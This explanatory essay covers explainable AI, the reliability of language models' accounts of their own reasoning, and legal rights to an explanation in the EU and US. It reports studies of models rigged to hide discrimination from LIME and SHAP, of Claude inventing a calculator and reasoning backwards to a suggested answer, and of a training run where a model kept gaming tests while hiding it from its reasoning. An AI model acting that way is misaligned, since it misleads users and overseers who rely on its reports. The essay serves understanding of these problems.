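Simple maps based on the slope of the model's output passed the test. But according to the summary in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, were independent of the model's weights and training data. Their maps looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which an untrained program can also do.

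Later work qualified this verdict. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images and the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the right answer, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to its own image network, which was built to be readable patch by patch, and found that randomising the weights changed the maps a great deal. The paper takes this as a sign that the maps show what the network sees. That goes too far. The test can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't prove that a method is good, because a map can depend on the weights and still misreport how the network uses a region.

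Dylan Slack and colleagues asked in 2020 whether a dishonest company could fool LIME and SHAP. Both methods feed the model altered copies of a person's data, many of which don't resemble any real person. Slack's team trained a detector to recognise these unrealistic copies. They built models that decided by race or sex alone when the input looked real, and by some harmless fact when it looked artificial.

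"Fooling LIME and SHAP" tested whether two methods for explaining a model's decisions could be made to conceal discrimination. It used records of 6,172 defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The models decided every real case by race or sex, but in most cases the explanations gave a harmless fact as the main reason. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, surveyed more than 300 publications and concluded that post hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model reasons fairly. Their argument covers methods that only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. An inspector who could examine the inside of Slack's rigged models would find the detector, which is a reason to give inspectors access to the model as well as an explanation.

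### Disagreement and the impossibility theorem

Honest companies have a different problem, because explanation methods often contradict one another. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had run into such contradictions at work, and compared six methods on four data sets of tables, text and images. One of their measures was the overlap between two methods' lists of the most important facts. If each method lists five facts and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 0.6. They also checked whether the methods put the facts in the same order and gave them the same sign.

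The methods often disagreed, and the practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. Some chose the method they liked best or the result that matched their intuition. The loan model suggests why more computing power won't settle these disputes, since LIME's −0.5 and the worst-case Shapley value of 0 differ even though both are free of error.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a stronger result about SHAP and a related method, integrated gradients. Both methods are *complete*, meaning the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. They are also *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of each fact, a fact's contribution depends only on its own function.

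Suppose a model uses only income. It gives an applicant who earns €30,000 a score of 0.3, and the average score of past applicants is 0.5. Because income is the only input, its Shapley value must be 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Two such models could both give her 0.3, even if the score rises with income around €30,000 in one and falls in the other. We can make the average 0.5 in both by adjusting the scores of people who earn over €60,000. Income then has a Shapley value of −0.2 in both models, so she can't tell from this value whether earning slightly more would help.

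Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for almost any question about how a model behaves near a given person, one can build two models that have the same attribution but different answers to the question, provided the type of model is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. Suppose someone uses the attribution to judge which of two behaviours a model has. If their rule recognises the first behaviour with a probability of at least p, whatever the rest of the model looks like, it can't guarantee more than a 1 − p probability of recognising the second, which random guessing could also achieve.

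This result covers the worst case, and explanations might do better on real models. So the team trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples from each, they changed one fact at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the model's output changed. Then they checked whether the explanations could predict if raising or lowering the fact would increase the output, and if the output was especially sensitive to it.

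SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the example, including LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method performed close to random guessing. All the methods are correct for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, but people can read a short linear model without them.

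Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model for it directly. To find out whether a loan model responds to small changes in income, the bank can submit the same application with many different incomes. This can take a lot of computing. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that when ten facts vary at once, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the facts moves the output by more than 1%. The four-case model takes four runs, and the table shows the results.

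### What changed by 2026

More recent work has made Shapley values quicker to compute but hasn't settled which version to use. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions that differ in how they fill in missing facts, using five data sets on credit, income, maternal health and fraud. To keep the comparison fair, they trained a network to produce each version's values in a single step.

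No version was best on every measure. The version whose explanations concentrated most on a few facts also gave the explanations that changed most when the input changed slightly. The researchers, several of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, attribute the differences to the definitions and not to errors in the fast approximation. That is convincing for most versions, but for one of them the approximation picked the same most important fact as the slow calculation only 53% of the time. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, none of the eight versions reliably improved decisions, though some made people more confident in their decisions.

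Sovrano and colleagues rate SHAP more favourably. They scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties relevant to the AI Act, and SHAP got 5 both for not naming irrelevant facts and for not missing relevant ones. LIME got 2 for each, and 1 for stability. The scores are expert judgements that ChatGPT drafted and the researchers revised, and they are meant only to rank the methods against each other. SHAP's 5 for not missing relevant facts is hard to reconcile with the loan model, where exact Shapley values give income 0 although a change in income alone would have reversed the decision. A bank that used these scores to choose a method would also have to choose a baseline, which could matter more than the choice of method.

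### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should stop trying to repair these methods, at least where decisions seriously affect someone's life. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she calls for models that are readable from the start.

If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, a bank could discard the model and use the explanation instead. So an explanation that is simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and an applicant can't tell whether she is in the 10%. Even a close match can give the wrong reasons. A model might predict arrests from age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in American data. An explanation that used race could predict nearly the same outcomes, and a defendant would then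 hear that the model had counted his race when it had not.

This argument works against imitations such as LIME's formula, but not against counterfactuals, which can be exactly true of the model without replacing it. Rudin objects that counterfactuals don't help people combine the model's output with information the model lacks. For example, COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. A judge who could read COMPAS's formula would see this and could allow for it, but a counterfactual about prior arrests would not reveal it.

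Explanations can also be true but give almost no information. Rudin shows a network's saliency maps for a photograph of a dog. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map of the evidence for "flute". Both maps show which parts of the image the network relies on, but not how it uses them.

Complicated models also make user errors more likely. If a questionnaire has 130 entries and clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of completed questionnaires will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A person can check a form with three entries at a glance.

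The case for readable models also depends on their accuracy. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or number of arrests. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable additive model instead. It won a prize, and by her account it performed as well as the black boxes. On an earlier project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, methods differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the method did.

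She also offers a reason to expect such results. Limited data usually can't single out one best model. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 test loans right, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so another that gets 79% right may be just as good. Often many different models fall within such a margin, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. This argument is plausible but doesn't guarantee that a simple model exists, and finding one can be hard.

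Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She thinks companies won't offer readable models unless required to, because it is hard to charge for each use of a model only a few lines long.

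### Images, language and the price of simplicity

Rudin's case for simple models is weakest where the input is not a table. A scorecard with points for individual pixels would be useless for recognising a dog, because the dog can appear anywhere in the photograph. Her answer is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. The network adds up these similarity scores to classify the bird, so the explanation describes the actual calculation and isn't made up afterwards. The network is about as accurate as the black box it came from.

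But only the last step is readable. Ordinary neural layers still compute the similarities, so a user can see that the network matched two heads but not whether it did so because of the markings, the colour or the lighting. This matters in medicine. Rudin cites a chest X-ray network that had picked up the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. A display of matching regions might well have exposed that mistake, since the word is in one place, but it would help less with a difference in overall brightness.

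Nobody has a readable model that can answer a letter or summarise a contract, although a scorecard that counts words can filter spam. A rule that allowed only readable models would therefore leave credit scoring much as it is but ban chatbots.

For tabular data, recent evidence mostly supports Rudin. In a 2025 study, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. The pneumonia models also support him. In the 1990s the readable formula was much less accurate than the network, but by 2015 a better kind of readable model had nearly closed the gap. The accuracy lost by using a simple model therefore depends partly on how hard someone has looked for a good one.

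Black-box models are improving too. Also in 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. On data sets of up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed the best earlier methods on average, even when those had been tuned for hours. Results like this don't show how much accuracy a bank would lose by using a scorecard, because averages over many data sets hide large differences between tasks. The bank can find out by training both kinds of model on its own past loans, as Rudin's milder rule would require.

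## Whether a language model's account of its own reasoning can be believed

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer, although nobody can read the model itself the way they read a scorecard. It will nearly always reply with a fluent, plausible explanation. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If these accounts were reliable, they would solve much of the explainability problem with very little effort.

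Suppose a bank has a language model read each loan application and recommend a decision. One file contains a note from the branch manager, "I'd turn this one down." The model recommends refusing the loan and writes that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. The applicant can't tell from this explanation whether her debts were the reason, or whether the model followed the note and would have recommended the loan without it.

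Whether a language model's account of its own reasoning can be believed depends on its faithfulness, which *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines as how closely the written steps match the mechanisms the model actually used. An explanation can be unfaithful even if every fact in it is true. For example, it may cite an applicant's high debts when those debts, though real, had nothing to do with the model's recommendation.

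### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The clearest example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, which researchers at Anthropic traced with the same kind of graph as for the capital of Texas. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer and leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

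To see what each feature responded to, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that don't mention addition. One was a citation of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, so the year of publication was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. This is good evidence for what the feature does, although the test used the citation, not 36 + 59.

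The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the graph showed the same two paths as before and no sign of carrying. Such graphs are incomplete, so they can't rule out a hidden carrying step.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, which usually describe carrying. It had to learn to calculate sums internally without such examples, because no text describes how a network should add. Ordinary training doesn't compare the explanation with the calculation, so it does nothing to make them match. The researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, and it correctly described how a person could add them.

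### Reasoning written before the answer

A language model produces each token from the ones before it. Reasoning written before the answer, known as a chain of thought, therefore becomes part of the model's input and can influence the answer, but an explanation written afterward can't.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning matched its internal computation in some cases but not in others. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model internally took the square root of 64, as it wrote. When another required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and researchers found no trace of a calculation.

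The researchers then gave the model the cosine problem again and added that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. (In radians it is about 0.76.) Its written reasoning presented the steps in the opposite order, starting with the cosine and ending with the answer.

When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning about the cosine consistently led to those answers, but its answer for the square root of 64 remained 8. The researchers chose these problems with a good idea of what they would find, so the examples show that backwards reasoning happens but not how often.

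### Experiments with planted hints

To measure how often written reasoning leaves out something important, researchers plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *CRoS* (2026) sets out a careful version of the test:

1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly without help.
2. Add a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to that wrong answer.
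4. Have another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

The score is the share of answers changed by the hint for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If the hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 50 of those cases, the score is 25%. The other 800 answers don't count. The questions are open-ended because a model choosing among four options could easily pick the hinted one by chance.

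According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), tests by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 both showed that models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it.

Models trained to reason at length before answering seem to describe their reasoning more faithfully than older ones. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, examined multiple-choice answers that a cue in the prompt had influenced. DeepSeek-R1, which had this training, described the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without it. A further experiment suggested that reward models, which developers use to score responses during training, make responses less faithful, possibly because they give higher scores to reasoning that merely sounds good.

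The results also depend heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. The bank would therefore learn little from a single faithfulness score about how the model treats notes from branch managers.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 12 reasoning models with published weights. These models write a long "thinking" text and then a separate answer for the user. In the 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model, the hint appeared in these places:

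| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking text mentions the hint | 32.3% | 55.4% |
| Thinking text omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The thinking text mentioned the hint in nearly 88% of cases, but the answer mentioned it in only about a third. So an applicant who receives only the answer would usually not learn about the manager's note, while an auditor with the thinking text usually would. The strongest closed models may behave differently, since their developers train them in other ways.

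These tests detect one kind of unfaithfulness, the omission of a known influence. If the reasoning omits the note, the debts it cites may still have affected the answer. It may also omit influences that nobody planted, even when it mentions the note.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. Suppose someone asks a model whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine and, separately, whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube. If it answers yes both times and gives a different argument each time, the arguments probably didn't produce the answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, though generally less in models trained to think at length.

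### An accidental penalty at Google

If a model's reasoning shows that it is doing something undesirable, an obvious response is to penalise such reasoning in training. Google did this by accident in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026), where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good grade without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise.

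Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that was not part of any model Google released. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning left out rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

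The 61% fall was in how often certain suspicious words appeared, not in how many shortcuts the model disclosed. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. Even at the end, someone reading the reasoning would have found most of the shortcuts, but the fall in suspicious words would have given a badly misleading picture of the trend.

A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training favours whichever leaves it with more reward. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grading no longer considered the reasoning, so the penalty is the likely cause, although this is only one pair of runs. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

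A bank with good intentions could cause the same problem by training its model to give only respectable reasons for refusals. The manager's note would disappear from the explanations but could still affect the decisions.

### When the model needs the written steps

Written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model can't reach the answer without it. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token, so in a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. To multiply 4,738 by 6,195, a model might write that 4,738 × 6,000 is 28,428,000 and that 4,738 × 195 is 923,910, and add these to get 29,351,910. If someone changes 923,910 to 933,910 in the text and the model now answers 29,361,910, it was using the written number.

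Researchers have tested whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by inserting mistakes into it, cutting it short or paraphrasing it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites evidence that some reasoning is "performative", because the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. In earlier tests, larger models showed more signs of unfaithful reasoning, perhaps because they could answer more of the questions without written reasoning.

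Unfortunately for the loan applicant, a language model can easily recommend a refusal without writing anything first, so her case is more like the performative ones than the long multiplication. Cases like hers are probably becoming more common, since newer models need the written steps less often.

Even the steps a model needs to reach its answer may not explain that answer well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* mentions a proposal to treat a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state", more like notes on scrap paper than a message to a reader. A model can depend on such notes even if they don't mean what a reader thinks they mean.

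### Limited access to internal states

There is some evidence that a model's statements about itself are more than imitations of what people write, although the addition example might suggest otherwise. In October 2025, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* described a way to test such statements against a known internal state. For example, researchers recorded a Claude model's internal values while it processed text in capital letters, and subtracted the values for a control text. They then added the difference to the model's internal values during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

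With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly identified the injected concept about 20% of the time. The models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, so the correct reports can't be lucky guesses. But a 20% success rate is far too low for an explanation that someone has to rely on, and the researchers call the ability "highly unreliable". They also warn that other details in a correct report, such as a remark that the thought felt unusually intense, may be invented. Some large open models can detect an injection without identifying the concept, and then guess a common word such as "apple".

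The researchers required a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. A model that says it is a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. The claim about carrying the 1 fails the accuracy requirement.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) found a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude can report much better than the rest of its processing. When researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and name it, the pattern for "soccer" was active before Claude answered "soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby", so its report depended on the internal state.

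These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and much of what it does bypasses them. In one test, researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Its report about the language did not reflect the processing that produced the Spanish text.

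A model may be able to report a thought without knowing its cause. Claude could name the sport it had picked, but that doesn't tell us why it picked soccer over rugby. The loan applicant needs to know the cause of the decision, and the evidence that models can report causes accurately is much weaker.

### People also misreport their reasons

Psychologists have found that people can also misreport the causes of their own behaviour. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with shared beliefs about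 what usually causes it. Such explanations can be right only when the real cause is one that people would expect.

The addition case is very similar, since the model also gave the explanation people would expect. But its explanations may not be as reliable as a person's. The model has learned from so many human explanations that it can produce a convincing one for almost any decision, including decisions it reached in ways no person would.

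The bank can test the model in a way that it can't test a loan officer. It can run the same application through the model many times with the manager's note and many times without it, whereas an officer who has read the note can't go back to not knowing what it says. If the recommendations differ between the two sets of runs, the note affected them, whatever the model wrote about the applicant's debts.

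## The legal right to an explanation and whether it helps to contest a decision

The refused applicant can't run the bank's model with and without the manager's note, because she doesn't have the model and may not know that the note exists. How much she can find out depends on her legal rights. Several European laws now give her a right to an explanation, but an explanation that satisfies them may not help her overturn a wrong decision.

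### From the GDPR to the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Noguera's *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* quotes Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but someone who faces such a decision can still give her point of view, contest the outcome and ask for a person to step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

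Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR's requirement to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions was a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which isn't binding. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that people could therefore demand only general information about a system, not the reasons for one decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it, for instance to contest the decision.

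Some courts preferred the narrower reading. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the weights its system gave each factor across all cases, and that an Austrian court took a similar view. On this reading, a bank could tell the applicant that income makes up 40% of its scores on average without telling her how her income affected her own score.

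SCHUFA, the largest German credit agency, calculates scores but doesn't grant loans, so it could argue that it made no decisions to explain. The bank made the decision but couldn't explain the score. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract.

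### A ten-euro phone contract

The next case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the proceedings as CK. The company relied on an automated credit check by Bisnode Austria, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria, as heise online's *ECJ* reports. The refusal was puzzling because CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

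CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute went to court. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by not properly explaining why it couldn't.

CK had now won but still had no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought the company had already done enough, so she went to the Administrative Court of Vienna. That court was inclined to order a great deal of disclosure, which CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary on the case, lists:

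- the data about CK that went into each factor of the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value
- other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule

With the last item, she could have checked whether the company treated her like everyone else. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the GDPR required. The CJEU answered three years later, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (27 February 2025).

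The CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of their own case. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, according to the judgment as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. This largely settled the 2017 dispute. The court agreed with its adviser, the Advocate General, who had found "a genuine right to an explanation" in the GDPR (AlgoSoc, 2024).

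Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't work out from a complex formula how the decision about them was made. The CJEU suggested that a company could instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. This approach would also rule out some technically correct answers, such as telling an applicant whose income was too low that their income had a Shapley value of zero.

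The words "actually applied" also mean that an easily understood list of factors that usually affect credit scores wouldn't satisfy the ruling unless it described what the company did with CK's data. The ruling doesn't specify how a court should check this when the model is a large neural network.

### Who weighs trade secrets

As a rule, Austrian law had excluded access that would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

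This takes the decision away from the company, which has an interest in secrecy. In the Loomis case, by contrast, the Wisconsin court accepted that the COMPAS formula would stay secret. Under the European procedure, though, a judge may still keep the formula from someone like CK and order a summary instead. She would then have to trust that the judge, perhaps with an expert's help, had checked the summary against the formula.

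On 11 March 2025, twelve days after the ruling, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade body to inform it of the judgment. CK's own case went back to the national court in Vienna, because the CJEU interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute itself.

### Three rights with different triggers

Since 20 November 2026, a second European right has applied to consumer loans under the new Consumer Credit Directive. The AI Act contains a third. The three overlap, but they apply to different decisions and bind different organizations:

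| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A credit check that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
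| Who must explain | Whoever controls the data, including a credit agency if the lender draws strongly on its score | The lender | The deployer |
| What they must explain | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

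Suppose a loan officer reads the score from the bank's network, looks through the file and makes the decision herself. The GDPR right applies only if the score largely determined the outcome, which the applicant may find hard to prove. The directive is much easier to invoke, because the credit check need only have *involved* automated processing. It also lets the applicant ask for a review of the decision. However, it covers only consumer credit. Most services that customers pay for as they use them fall outside it, probably including CK's phone contract. Because it is a directive, an applicant also has to rely on the national law that implements it.

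The type of software matters only under the AI Act. If a bank used hand-written rules instead of a trained model, Article 86 would not apply, but the other two rights still could. Sovrano and colleagues list three layers of duties to explain in the Act, and only Article 86 entitles the affected person to an explanation. The others require providers to write technical documentation and instructions for use.

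It is unclear whether Article 86 is already in effect. It belongs to the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, whose general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the 2026 postponement concerned a different chapter, on high-risk systems. Read literally, Article 86 therefore applies now. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes listed systems high-risk is in the postponed chapter. A bank could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk until December 2027. This is probably the better reading, since the right would otherwise depend on a classification that isn't yet in force. Even after December 2027, the exemption for older systems that don't change significantly may keep many existing models outside Article 86.

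Górski thinks Article 86 won't matter for credit scoring. Under its third paragraph, it applies only "to the extent that" other EU law doesn't provide the same right, and the Consumer Credit Directive does so for credit. This is convincing for ordinary consumer loans, but the wording seems to let Article 86 apply where the directive doesn't, as with most mortgages, unless the GDPR already gives the applicant the same explanation.

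### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must either state its main specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can cite "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", but cannot say only that she failed to reach the minimum score.

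The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, even if they look odd. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car.

Lenders have some freedom in choosing which factors to name. They may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets these points:

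| | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 26 | 38 |
| Payment history | 15 | 25 | 28 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, she is 6 points short on income and 10 on payment history, so the lender would name payment history first. Compared with all applicants, she is 18 points short on income and 13 on payment history, so the lender would name income first. The choice of baseline can change which reason comes first, as it can with Shapley values.

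In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they had to give reasons for their decisions even if their model was too complex to explain. An agency can withdraw guidance like this, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

The American duty has a broader trigger than the GDPR's, and applicants get the reasons, or notice that they can ask for them, without having to invoke a right. But it requires less of lenders, who don't have to describe their procedure, show how different data would have changed the result or have a person review the decision. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, is probably more useful to someone who wants to challenge a refusal. If the lender used a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors.

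### Recourse and contestability

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it would have lent to her if she had earned €5,000 more. If its decision was right, she now knows how much more she needs to earn. But if the bank entered her income wrongly, she needs the bank to correct the number instead.

An explanation can help people seek recourse, by changing their own circumstances to get a different decision, or contest the decision, by showing that it was wrong and having it reversed. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe recourse as forward-looking and contestability as backward-looking, and point out that the two often need different counterfactuals. A counterfactual about her savings can help an applicant plan. One about her race can't, but it may be the best possible evidence of discrimination. A bank that sends only one counterfactual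 therefore can't be expected to serve both purposes.

Freiesleben and colleagues define precisely what makes a decision wrong. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches y, so that the bank lends only to people who would repay. Nobody knows y in advance, so the bank has to rely on the probability p(x) that someone with the facts x would repay, and choose a threshold τ. A decision is *epistemically correct* if the bank lends exactly when

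p(x) > τ

Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and 90 of 100 applicants with the same facts would repay. Lending to all 100 is epistemically correct, although ten of the decisions will turn out normatively wrong. The bank doesn't know p either, so its actual decision depends on its model's estimate of p and on the facts in its records, both of which can be wrong.

Under this approach, an applicant has to persuade the bank only that it misjudged her by its own standard, not that it should take more risks. That makes sense for disputes that never reach a court, but it leaves out complaints about the standard itself, such as a claim that the threshold is too strict or that the data reflect past discrimination.

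### When a counterfactual exposes someone else's error

Freiesleben and colleagues constructed an example to show why a counterfactual may not help. Each applicant has a single number x between 0 and 1, which we can think of as savings. The true probability of repayment equals x, and the bank should lend if it is above 0.5. But the model is badly wrong. Its estimate is 2x for applicants below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the others, so it rises to 1 in the middle and then falls again:

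| Savings (and true probability) | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Lend | Refuse |
| 0.74 | 0.52 | Lend | Lend |
| 0.76 | 0.48 | Refuse | Lend |

The applicant with savings of 0.20 learns that she would have got the loan with savings of 0.26, as her neighbour did. (The original example puts the neighbour at 0.25, where the estimate is exactly 0.5 and just misses the threshold.) She may reasonably complain that the bank treats two very similar people differently. But the model is wrong only about the neighbour, so correcting the error would take away the neighbour's loan without giving her one.

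The applicant at 0.76 also learns that someone very similar would have got the loan, and her refusal really is wrong. So a counterfactual can show that one of two decisions is wrong without showing which. Even that assumes the two people should get the same decision. Any threshold separates some very similar people, and a bank may rightly lend to an 18-year-old and refuse a 17-year-old.

Explanations that describe the direction of an effect have a similar problem. For an applicant at 0.6, LIME would correctly report that more savings lower the model's score. This absurd relationship shows that the estimates are wrong, yet the model makes the correct decision for this applicant and for everyone within 0.1 of her.

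These examples prove that such explanations can fail, but not that they usually do. A bank is unlikely to use a model this bad. But nearly every model makes some errors, so finding one in a case similar to an applicant's is weak evidence about hers.

### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence justify reversing a decision: conflicting predictions from equally good models, wrong data about the person, and relevant facts that the model didn't use.

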